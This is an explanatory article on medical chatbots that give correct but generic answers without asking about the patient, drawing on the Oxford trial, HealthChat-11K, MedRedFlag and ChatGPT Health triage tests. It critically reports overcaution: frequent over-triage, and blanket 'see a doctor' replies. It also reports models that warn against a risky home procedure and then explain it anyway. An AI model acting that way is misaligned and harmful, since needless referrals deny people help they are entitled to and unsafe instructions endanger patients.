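# Correct but generic: why medical chatbots need to ask about the patient before answering

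## What it means for a correct answer to miss the patient

A health chatbot's answer is informally called "correct nonsense" when its statements are true of people in general, but the right advice for the person asking depends on facts that the person has not given and the chatbot has not asked for. Such an answer is often merely useless, but sometimes dangerous.

Many people now ask chatbots medical questions. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician, so no professional had yet questioned them about the problem. OpenAI said in July 2026 that ChatGPT gets more than 300 million health queries a week, according to the Chinese news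 feature *医生，豆包说你诊断错了* ("Doctor, Doubao says you got the diagnosis wrong"; 凤凰网, 2026). Ant Afu, a Chinese medical chatbot, was handling over 10 million health queries a day by January 2026. The feature's only figure for Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot, is a guess of 20 to 30 million a day, made on a podcast by the founder of a rival company. Even the low end of that guess exceeds the roughly 12.7 million visits a day that Chinese hospitals handled in 2025.

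### One question, several patients

If someone asks a chatbot "What painkiller can I take for a headache?", it might reply that ibuprofen and paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) both relieve ordinary headaches, and that adults can buy either without a prescription. This answer is correct, and it is good advice for a healthy thirty-year-old. But it is also generic, meaning that it would be the same for anyone who asked, whatever their age, illnesses or medicines.

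Suppose the person takes a blood thinner such as warfarin or apixaban. Ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and makes platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, less sticky, so someone whose blood already clots slowly runs a much higher risk of a serious bleed. In a person with kidney disease, ibuprofen can cause acute kidney failure within a few days, because damaged kidneys rely on hormone-like substances called prostaglandins to keep blood flowing through them, and ibuprofen blocks their production. From about the twentieth week of pregnancy, ibuprofen can harm the baby's kidneys and reduce the fluid around the baby, and doctors generally recommend paracetamol instead. A bad headache in the second half of pregnancy can also be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, in which case a same-day blood pressure check matters more than any tablet. Paracetamol isn't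 always suitable either, for instance when the person has severe liver disease or is already taking a cold remedy that contains it.

"Ibuprofen relieves headaches" is true for all of these people, but it doesn't follow that each of them can take ibuprofen, because that depends on the person. Patient context means the facts about a person that can change the right advice. An underspecified query is a question whose right answer depends on patient context the person has not given. A generic answer is a fault only when the query is underspecified. How ibuprofen differs from paracetamol doesn't depend on patient context, so everyone who asks about it should get the same answer.

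Real examples resemble the invented one. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors corrected a language model's draft answers to questions from cataract patients in India. They found most of the drafts accurate, but some gave fasting instructions suited to general anaesthesia, although local anaesthesia is standard there. Spivey's *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice* describes the work of Monica Agrawal, a computer scientist at Duke University whose team analysed 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots. Agrawal worries about answers that are "technically correct but medically inappropriate because they lack context", which Spivey distinguishes from hallucinations, or made-up facts.

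That distinction matters because the remedies differ. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which researchers planted one made-up disease, symptom or test in each of several fictional cases. Leading chatbots routinely explained the made-up detail with confidence, and adding a one-line caution to the prompt significantly reduced the errors. But such a caution can't supply missing facts about a patient, such as that the person with the headache takes warfarin.

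A factual error is different again, because a checker with a textbook can find it without knowing anything about the patient. The same checker would find nothing wrong with the headache answer. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* gives the result of one check for factual errors in its title. The researchers asked five chatbots fifty questions each in February 2025, and they wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use of current models.

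Triage means deciding what level of care a person needs and how soon, and an over-cautious chatbot sets that level too high. Hua and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, did so for 64.8% of the written cases that called only for care at home. Such advice is wrong for the patient and fills waiting rooms. Excessive caution overlaps with correct nonsense in one common reply, which tells everyone with any headache to consult a doctor.

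Reviewers who check for generic text separately from errors find a lot of it. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT in explaining complex medical reports to patients*, Sun, Reiter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 six mock cancer reports and asked it the sorts of questions that patients and doctors ask. Clinicians then marked up 27 of the responses. Per response, they noted 0.67 accuracy problems and 1.7 content problems, a category that included text that was too vague, too technical or not tailored to the patient. One response told a patient to expect treatments that "may include chemotherapy, radiation, or other targeted therapies". GPT-4 is an old model, but it had the patient's report, so missing patient context cannot explain everything. A chatbot can also fail to use relevant facts it already has, and asking more questions does not fix that.

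### Why clinicians ask first

Doctors deal with underspecified queries by history-taking, the structured questioning of a patient before judging what is wrong and what to do. They do not wait for the patient to volunteer the facts, because knowing which facts matter takes medical knowledge. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Better Health Conversations* that laypeople who want to know the cause of their symptoms may not know what to share. A man who takes apixaban for an irregular heartbeat thinks of it as his heart pill, and nothing about a headache would prompt him to mention it. Medical schools teach history-taking and examine students on it. Ayman Ali, a surgical resident who works with Agrawal, told Spivey that doctors learn "to interrogate the broader context" of a question, and that language models do not redirect people in the same way.

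A doctor will want to know how fast a headache came on. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two volunteers who told GPT-4o about symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed. GPT-4o advised the one who mentioned a sudden onset to seek help at once, and the one who wrote of a "terrible headache" to rest in a dark room.

Other experts face this problem too. Freeman and Ruparel (2025), in *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe*, interviewed 26 experts from several fields about the questions non-experts bring them and found three recurring strategies. Experts zoom in when a request is broad and they need details, zoom out when the question or an assumption behind it is too narrow, and reframe when the question states the underlying need badly or leaves it out.

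All three apply to the headache. Zooming in means asking which medicines the person takes. Zooming out might mean asking how often they take painkillers, because taking them on many days a month can itself cause headaches, in which case the choice between two brands doesn't matter. Reframing means questioning the assumption that the problem is pain. If a customer wants something strong for a headache that struck within seconds, a pharmacist sends them to hospital because it could be an emergency.

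Zooming in gets patient context most directly, through a clarifying question, which is a specific question the system asks to get a missing fact. Reframing can sometimes happen without a question, when the false assumption is already in the patient's text. *MedRedFlag* (2026) measures that ability. A language model judge gives a reply one point for each false assumption in the patient's question that the reply clearly addresses, and zero for each one it doesn't. A chatbot could therefore score well without ever asking patients about their medicines.

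### Where the missing fact is

"Ambiguity" covers several problems, and a fix for one may not help with another. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of ambiguity.

A question is linguistically ambiguous when its wording can be read in more than one way. "Can I take two for my headache?" might mean two tablets or two different drugs. A system can often resolve this by rewriting the query more clearly before it answers.

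Knowledge ambiguity is a gap in the model's information. For example, the model may have no information on a new migraine drug, or it may be unable to tell which meaning of an abbreviation is intended. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input.

A query has intent ambiguity when it is unclear what the person wants. Someone who asks about painkillers may want to get through a meeting, or may be frightened and trying to decide whether to go to hospital. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, and found that they often took patients' queries very literally. The replies were technically true and answered the question asked, but did not always tell people what they needed to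 know. Retrieving more documents does not fix this, because a literal reading of the query also skews which facts and sources the system picks.

Contextual ambiguity is missing patient context, and Abbasian and colleagues argue that it has received less attention than the other three. Their example is "What should I take for a headache?", sent without medical history or current medicines. The wording is clear, the purpose is plain enough, and the model may have excellent information about every painkiller on the market. A literature search will find an accurate warning about ibuprofen and warfarin, but neither searching nor rephrasing the question can reveal whether this person takes warfarin. The system has to get that fact from the person, their medical record, or the packaging of their medicines.

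The best test of this argument is *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026), which followed 73 patients having surgery for skin cancer as they practised a 14-step dressing procedure on a mock wound. The patients could ask questions of a voice assistant that a researcher was secretly operating. Of the 160 questions that needed a response, 67 (41.9%) depended on information that was not in the procedure. This was mostly the state of the dressing or wound, or which object the patient was holding, and occasionally what the patient had done earlier. A typical question was "Is this the tape?"

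Bali and colleagues then replayed the questions to seven language models, first with the conversation alone, then with the full procedure, and then with a four-page handout on aftercare as well. The extra medical information reduced the mean error rate from 68% to 55%, though the best model still erred on 39% of the questions with everything supplied. But when given the full procedure, six of the seven models more often moved the patient on to a later step before anything in the conversation had established that the current one was complete. Across the models, 35 responses newly jumped ahead in this way and 7 stopped doing so. When the researchers repeated the test on six current models with explicit instructions to avoid the known errors, the failures were less frequent but still occurred.

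The 41.9% figure is specific to people dressing a wound, who ask about things in their hands. Someone typing about a headache at a desk would need to fill in different missing details. The finding about reference material applies beyond wound care: adding it removed some errors but provided no information about the patient's actual situation.

### What a question is worth

None of this means a chatbot should always ask. Questions take time, and some could not change the advice whatever the reply. Decision theory has a standard way to work out what a missing fact is worth, called the expected value of perfect information:

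**V = Σ p(c) · max U(a, c) − max Σ p(c) · U(a, c)**

Here c is one possible patient context, such as "takes blood thinners", and p(c) is the probability that the person is in that context, given what they have typed so far. U(a, c) measures how good advice a is for someone in context c, and is negative if the advice does harm. Σ means adding up over all the contexts, and max means taking the piece of advice with the highest value. The first half of the formula is the average result of learning the context and then choosing the best advice for it. The second half is the result of choosing one piece of advice for everybody, and V is the difference between the two halves.

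The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 90% of people who ask about headaches have no reason to avoid either drug, and 10% take blood thinners.

| Context | Share of askers | Value of ibuprofen | Value of paracetamol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contraindication | 90% | 10 | 7 |
| Takes blood thinners | 10% | −60 | 7 |

If the chatbot doesn't ask, recommending ibuprofen to everyone is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−60) = 3 and recommending paracetamol to everyone is worth 7, so paracetamol is the best single answer. If it asks first, it can recommend ibuprofen to people who have no contraindication and paracetamol to those on blood thinners, which is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7. The question is therefore worth up to 9.7 − 7 = 2.7.

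Asking first is worth 2.7 more than recommending paracetamol to everyone. People on blood thinners already get the safer drug under that blanket recommendation, so the whole gain goes to the other 90%, who get the drug that works better for them. Asking is worth 6.7 more than recommending ibuprofen to everyone, and all of that gain comes from avoided bleeds. A generic answer that names both drugs and leaves the choice open falls between the two blanket recommendations. If half the askers pick each drug regardless of their situation, the generic answer is worth 5, which is less than recommending paracetamol to everyone.

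The words "up to" are needed because the formula assumes a full and truthful reply. If only half of the users answer, and the silence of the rest gives no hint of their context, the gain halves to 1.35. Wrong replies are worse than missing ones. Some people on apixaban will say they take no blood thinner because they have never heard it called one, and they then get ibuprofen at −60. With these numbers, asking stops being worthwhile once about 40% of the people on blood thinners give the wrong reply. For that reason, "Which medicines do you take?" is probably a safer question than "Do you take a blood thinner?"

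V can never be negative, since a chatbot could always ignore what it learns, but it can easily be zero. If ibuprofen had a value of 6 instead of 10 for people without a contraindication, paracetamol would be the best advice in both rows, and the result would be 7 whether or not the chatbot asked first. A more serious case is a person who reports a sudden headache, the worst of their life, and a stiff neck. These are red flags, symptoms that signal possible serious illness and call for prompt care. The advice is to call an ambulance whether or not the person takes blood thinners, has kidney disease or is pregnant, so a question about medicines has no value and the delay does harm. The relevant property is determinability, or whether the information already given settles the answer regardless of any missing facts.

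### Answer, answer with conditions, ask or defer

A chatbot can reply in four ways. One is to answer directly, which is right when the answer can be determined or when the stakes are too low to justify asking a question.

A chatbot can answer with conditions, such as "Ibuprofen works well, but if you take blood thinners, use paracetamol instead." This is the strongest alternative to asking, because in the invented example it is worth the full 9.7 and takes no extra turn, provided that readers know which condition applies to them. But a complete reply about ibuprofen would also have to cover kidney disease, pregnancy, stomach ulcers, heart failure and some forms of asthma, and the person with the headache would have to sort through it all. Abbasian and colleagues warn that lists of possible answers with several caveats may overwhelm or mislead patients. Hua and colleagues print a ChatGPT reply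 to a complaint of dizziness in which the questions come last, after home remedies and a long list of emergencies. A conditional answer is hard to beat when there are only one or two conditions that anybody would recognise, but asking works better when there are seven.

The third option is to ask. This is appropriate when the person can supply a fact that could change the advice but is unlikely to mention it unprompted. A chatbot asking clarifying questions without being told to is called context-seeking.

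Finally, the assistant can defer by declining to answer and passing the decision to a clinician. This makes sense when the person cannot supply the missing fact, as when the choice of drug depends on kidney function that nobody has measured. But deferral is not a good response to every uncertainty. Bali and colleagues object that refusing whenever the needed information is unavailable would leave many patients' questions unresolved. They propose choosing the form of help based on what the patient and the assistant can each reliably establish. For example, an assistant that cannot see the tape could describe it and let the patient check.

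A chatbot can also combine the four replies, for example by suggesting paracetamol for now and asking about medicines before it says anything about ibuprofen. In the invented example, people who never reply still get advice worth 7, and the average for those who do reply rises to 9.7.

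## The Oxford trial: what people leave out when they ask a chatbot

The largest study of whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions is a randomised trial from the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek care. Participants who consulted a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than those who used their usual sources, and they were worse at naming a possible cause. Yet the same chatbots nearly always named a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the full scenario.

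### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems people might face at home, ranging from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), one described a young man who developed a severe headache after a night out, and another described a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Each scenario gave the person's symptoms, medical history and some details of their life. It also included irrelevant facts, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

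The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right level of care. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain each scenario, and the researchers pooled their lists.

The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups, each matched to the UK adult population. People in three groups had to consult a language model at least once per scenario. One group used GPT-4o, which had the most users at the time, and another used Llama 3, whose freely available weights make it a likely base for specialised medical systems. The third used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine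 or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses, with at most two from any one person.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, and people in all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The GPT-4o users were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

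The models' judgement partly explains the level-of-care result. Even when given every fact, they chose the wrong level in almost half of the cases, so perfect communication would not have helped participants very much. The models' judgement can't explain the gap of 60 percentage points in naming conditions, but the scoring probably widens it. One correct condition counted as a success and wrong guesses were not penalised, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

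### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition at any point in each conversation, which lets us distinguish what went wrong before the chatbot's suggestions from what went wrong after them.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
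| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models' success rate fell by about 26 percentage points when a person had to describe the problem. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so more than half of the total loss came after a chatbot had mentioned something relevant. Command R+ was the weakest model on its own and mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation, but its users named the fewest. The differences between the three models are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that the model with the best medical knowledge helps people most.

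To see how the early losses happened, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In the other 9, they never did. For example, a participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. With only 30 transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

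The two brain-bleed conversations described earlier come from this trial, and they show how much can depend on one detail. Both participants had the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space between the brain and the tissues that cover it, and both told GPT-4o about a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", in the wording Science News quotes, and GPT-4o sent them for emergency care. The other reported a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o told them to rest because it might be a migraine. A real patient who followed that advice might have died.

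Bean and colleagues present this pair as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to very similar messages, but only one participant mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a difference that matters to a doctor. The headache of a subarachnoid haemorrhage typically reaches full strength within seconds or minutes, whereas a migraine usually builds more slowly. If GPT-4o had asked how quickly the headache came on, the other participant could presumably have found the answer in the scenario.

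The missing detail may not have caused the bad advice, because the two participants also described the strength of the pain differently. Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab behind the trial, told Science News that the reason for such different responses isn't known. GPT-4o arguably had enough information to recommend urgent care anyway, though the speed of onset would have helped with the diagnosis. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis, so the person needed urgent care however fast the headache had come on.

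Other transcripts contained errors that asking the user questions would not have prevented. Twice a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. Twice a model focused on a minor term in the message, once "pre-eclampsia" and once "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK. Some participants recovered from such errors. After Llama 3 misread the symptoms in the kidney stone scenario, one participant steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion.

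The trial doesn't provide a count of how often the models asked for more information, but a smaller test from September 2025 gives some idea. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, researchers entered ten short written patient cases into ChatGPT, Gemini and the NHS 111 online symptom checker. ChatGPT asked one follow-up question across all ten cases, about a sprained ankle, and Gemini asked none. The symptom checker sent three cases straight to the emergency number and asked between 8 and 22 questions about each of the other seven. Still, 27 of the 30 results across the three tools matched the correct level of care. The chatbots lost little by not asking because the cases already contained the important facts, whereas the Oxford participants often left such facts out.

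The later losses, between the chatbot's suggestions and the participant's answer, had a different cause. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have judged the advice as they would a person's, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully reply.

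A clarifying question can directly recover only what the user left out, and only if the user is willing to answer. Google has tested that willingness separately. Asking might also reduce the later losses, because a model with more facts could offer one likely explanation instead of two or three doubtful ones. The trial can't confirm this because it had no group using a chatbot that asked more questions.

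### Exam questions and simulated patients as substitutes for people

Developers often test medical models without human users because it is quick and cheap. Bean and colleagues examined whether two common tests of this kind would have predicted their trial's results.

For the exam test, the researchers took 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They then compared each model's exam score on a topic with the success rate of the people who had used that model for the matching scenario, which gave 30 comparisons. The exam score was higher than the participants' rate of naming a relevant condition in all 30, and higher than their rate of choosing the right level of care in 26. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so exam scores can't easily be adjusted to estimate how well people would do with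 a model. In several comparisons, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of participants succeeded. Some of the exam scores are very noisy because they are based on few questions (only six covered tinnitus), but noise alone would not explain gaps of that size.

A simulated patient is a language model that plays a patient, using a case file that the model under test can't see. Testing with a simulated patient seems closer to real use than an exam, because the model under test has to hold a conversation. The researchers replaced their participants with GPT-4o, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and gave it the same scenarios and questions. For each scenario, GPT-4o had ten conversations with each of the three models, 300 in total.

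The simulated patients did much better than real participants. They chose the right level of care in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. Their results also varied much less than those of real participants given the same scenario and model. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose the wrong one.

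A simulation that made every task look easier could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hardest. To test that, the researchers fitted a line to the average scores for each scenario. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people did 10 points better too. For level of care, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not predict the human results. Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios and has a wide margin of error, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

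*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) suggests why simulated users do so well. It compared 31 language models acting as users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, none of them medical. The simulated users were more uniform and cooperative, gave more information up front, and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. If simulated patients behave the same way, they will volunteer details that a person would have left out, and a chatbot that never asks questions will look safer in testing than it is.

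These results apply only partly to later medical benchmarks. In the Oxford simulation, GPT-4o played the patient and had to decide which symptoms to mention and which of the chatbot's suggestions to accept. In many later benchmarks, the simulated patient only answers questions and the tested model's own conclusion is graded, so people ignoring good advice no longer lowers the score. These benchmarks still assume that patients understand each question and answer accurately. A simulated patient with apixaban in its case file will probably say yes when a chatbot asks about blood thinners, while a real patient may not know that apixaban is one. A high score therefore shows that a model can gather facts from someone who reliably provides them.

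### Acted symptoms and real messages

None of the Oxford participants was ill; they earned £2.25 for reading about someone else's symptoms. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not capture the stress and urgency of a real emergency. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which also used acted scenarios with online participants, notes that lower stakes may weaken people's emotional responses.

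The participants were paid volunteers acting as patients, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the result. A person in pain has more reason to describe it carefully and read the whole reply. But the volunteers had a written summary of every relevant fact, while a real patient has to remember those facts and recognise that they matter. The control group was acting too, so the comparison between the groups is more trustworthy than any individual percentage.

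Conversations that people started for their own reasons provide a check on the trial. The 11,000 conversations that Agrawal's team at Duke analysed form a dataset called HealthChat-11K. To build it, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025, *What's Up, Doc?*) used a language model to filter two large public collections of chatbot conversations, and kept those in which people sought health information. The dataset contains roughly 25,000 user messages, with an average length of 24 tokens, or somewhat fewer than 24 words.

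Real users left out context much as the volunteers did. One asked how to lower a blood test result and mentioned only later that a clinician had called the result genetic and said nothing could be done about it. Paruchuri and colleagues treat missing context as a case study and do not estimate how common it is. They also analysed only what users wrote, because many of the chatbots' replies were years old, so how often the chatbots in HealthChat-11K asked for more information is not yet known.

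The length of the conversations is indirect evidence of how often chatbots lacked details they needed. In 55% of conversations, the user sent only one message, so the chatbot never received anything that message left out, either because it didn't ask or because the user didn't answer. That figure is an upper limit on the share of conversations in which a user's only message left out a necessary detail, because many health questions, such as "What is a vasectomy?", have the same answer for everybody.

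The team counted leading questions, in which someone asks whether a particular drug will work for their condition instead of asking what the best treatment is. These appeared in about 23% of messages that asked about treatment. They resemble the narrow questions from the Oxford transcripts. They also make missing context harder to notice, because the user has already settled on a diagnosis and a remedy and has no reason to describe the symptoms.

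Many leading questions are harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of them, and one judged that 26 asked about an inappropriate treatment, while the other judged that 28 did. Both flagged the same question in only 18 cases (24% of the 75), which suggests that even experts find it hard to tell from a short message whether a treatment suits the person. In one clear case, a user wanted to perform a medical procedure on their child at home. The chatbot said that only professionals should do it, but then explained how to do it.

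HealthChat-11K has its own biases. It contains only English conversations, some of the users were probably students or researchers, and people may hold back when they know their messages will end up in a public dataset. It supports the Oxford finding that people omit important facts, but it can't confirm how often they do.

### How clinicians answer the same questions

The chatbot that explained the procedure answered the question exactly as the user had asked it. Agrawal's team wanted to know how often clinicians don't do this. Spivey describes their plan to study AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply to patients, and *MedRedFlag* reports the results.

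The researchers used GPT-5 to compare the question in each of 33,090 posts with the question the clinician's reply addressed. After further filtering, they kept 1,103 posts, about 3%, in which the clinician had corrected a false assumption and steered the patient towards a different question. The filters removed some genuine cases, so the real share is probably higher, but most patients on the forum seem to have asked a question that a clinician was willing to answer as it stood.

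The team then gave 100 of the 1,103 questions to five language models. GPT-5 corrected at least one false assumption in 88% of its replies, but in 73% it also provided the information that the clinicians had deliberately withheld. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter from it. Foot infections can become dangerous quickly in people with diabetes, so she needs to be seen in person at once. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, but then gave her instructions for removing it.

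When the researchers told the models in advance which assumptions were false, the replies improved, but Claude Opus 4.5 still went along with the harmful request in 33% of cases. Clarifying questions wouldn't solve this part of the problem, because the woman had already mentioned her age, the insulin and the red toe. They might help in other cases, such as when a person who had found a small lump under the arm asked about the best treatments for lymphoma. A clinician would want to hear more about the lump before accepting that diagnosis. The doctors who reviewed the replies found that the models tended to skip this step.

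The comparison favors the clinicians because *MedRedFlag* includes only posts in which a clinician had redirected the patient, so the clinicians were counted as right every time. *MedRedFlag* also doesn't measure how often a model redirects someone whose question was reasonable.

### Newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but they doubt that this will necessarily carry over to real users. Better medical knowledge could do little to improve how well the models named conditions, since they already succeeded in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario. A newer model could still do better with people if it asked for missing facts or explained its conclusions more clearly, but the trial provides no evidence either way.

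Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with human participants and models from 2026. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who worked on the trial argues that studies of newer models show the same problems with triage. In one such study, *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 vignettes to 22 versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and found no overall improvement in newer versions. The best version, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 74% of the time. This suggests that advice on where to seek care had not improved as quickly as other abilities, but the study involved no users, so it can't show whether people and chatbots now communicate any better.

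Other evidence suggests that a test's format can make recent models look worse than they are. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios from an earlier study of ChatGPT Health. In one version of the test, the models had to pick from four options and could not ask clarifying questions. In the other, they received messages in the style of a patient. Its title attributes the failures to the exam format. That criticism doesn't explain the Oxford trial's results, because participants could type whatever they liked and the chatbots were free to ask questions. The newer test doesn't replace the trial either, because its patient-style messages did not come from people who had to decide for themselves what to mention.

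## ChatGPT Health: personal records and the urgency of care

Medical records contain some of the facts that people leave out when they describe a problem to a chatbot. A patient who thinks of apixaban as a heart pill may not mention it, but the clinic that prescribed it will have it on file. A chatbot that can read the file may not need to ask about the drug. OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT Health, which it launched in January 2026 and now calls Health in ChatGPT.

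In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, Benton (2026) interviews Jordan Dale, Houston Methodist's chief health AI officer, who welcomes patients using the product as long as they show him the conversation.

### What ChatGPT Health can read

At launch, ChatGPT Health was a separate area inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI admitted a small group of users from a waitlist. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), users in the United States could connect their medical records, including lab results, visit summaries and clinical history. They could also connect Apple Health, for activity and sleep data from an iPhone, and apps such as the diet tracker MyFitnessPal. ChatGPT Health remembered earlier health conversations and could draw on the user's other chats, but health information did not pass back to those chats.

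OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the separate health area. In July OpenAI therefore let ChatGPT use connected information in any conversation, with the user's permission, and began opening the feature to all adult users in the United States. By late November, OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* also listed Android's Health Connect as a source and described unprompted updates when new records arrive. Users can correct their lists of conditions and medicines, but this doesn't change the provider's records.

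### What a record can and cannot supply

A medical record spares people from recalling drug names, old diagnoses and past test results, and from working out which of them matter. In Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026), an OpenAI executive describes how ChatGPT used stored medical history to flag an antibiotic as risky. This is one anecdote from the company that makes the product, but it shows the kind of fact a patient might not think to mention.

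Medical records do not contain today's symptoms. They may show a history of migraine, but not that this headache reached full strength within seconds. In the Oxford trial, one participant left out where the pain was and how often it came, and records would not have supplied either detail. Records also tend to omit medicines bought without a prescription, unless a clinician asked about them and wrote down the reply. They cannot show what the person wants from the chatbot's answer.

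A record can also be out of date. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after the person has stopped taking it. In the invented headache example, that error does little harm, because someone who no longer takes a blood thinner gets paracetamol, worth 7, instead of ibuprofen, worth 10. A missing entry is much worse, because if the apixaban came from a clinic that the user hasn't connected, a chatbot that relies on the record will recommend ibuprofen, worth −60. Relying on a listed blood thinner is therefore safer than relying on the absence of one, and "Have you started any new medicines?" can be worth asking even when the chatbot has the record.

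The chatbot also has to use the record when it is relevant. OpenAI advises users to add "@Health" to a message if ChatGPT doesn't use their data when they expect it to. But someone who doesn't know that apixaban matters when choosing a headache tablet has no reason to expect ChatGPT to check their record.

### The triage test

Two days after the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how well ChatGPT Health judges urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) bases its main results on 30 medical scenarios, each written as two vignettes, or short patient cases. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs, examination findings and lab results.

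ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians set the right answers by classifying every vignette independently and then agreeing on a level of urgency, with clinical guidelines as evidence. Half of the scenarios had one right answer, and for the other half the researchers accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

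The researchers entered each vignette 16 times, which gave 960 responses. They varied the patient's race (Black or white) and gender (man or woman), whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. The table covers the 480 responses to scenarios with one right answer.

| Right answer | Scenarios | Too low | Too high | Correct with measurements | Correct without measurements |
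|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | – | 64.8% | 65.6% | 4.7% |
| Doctor within weeks | 4 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 1.2% | 21.9% | 86.2% | 67.5% |
| Emergency department now | 2 | 51.6% | – | 43.8% | 53.1% |

The most widely quoted result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure comes from 64 responses about only two conditions: an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

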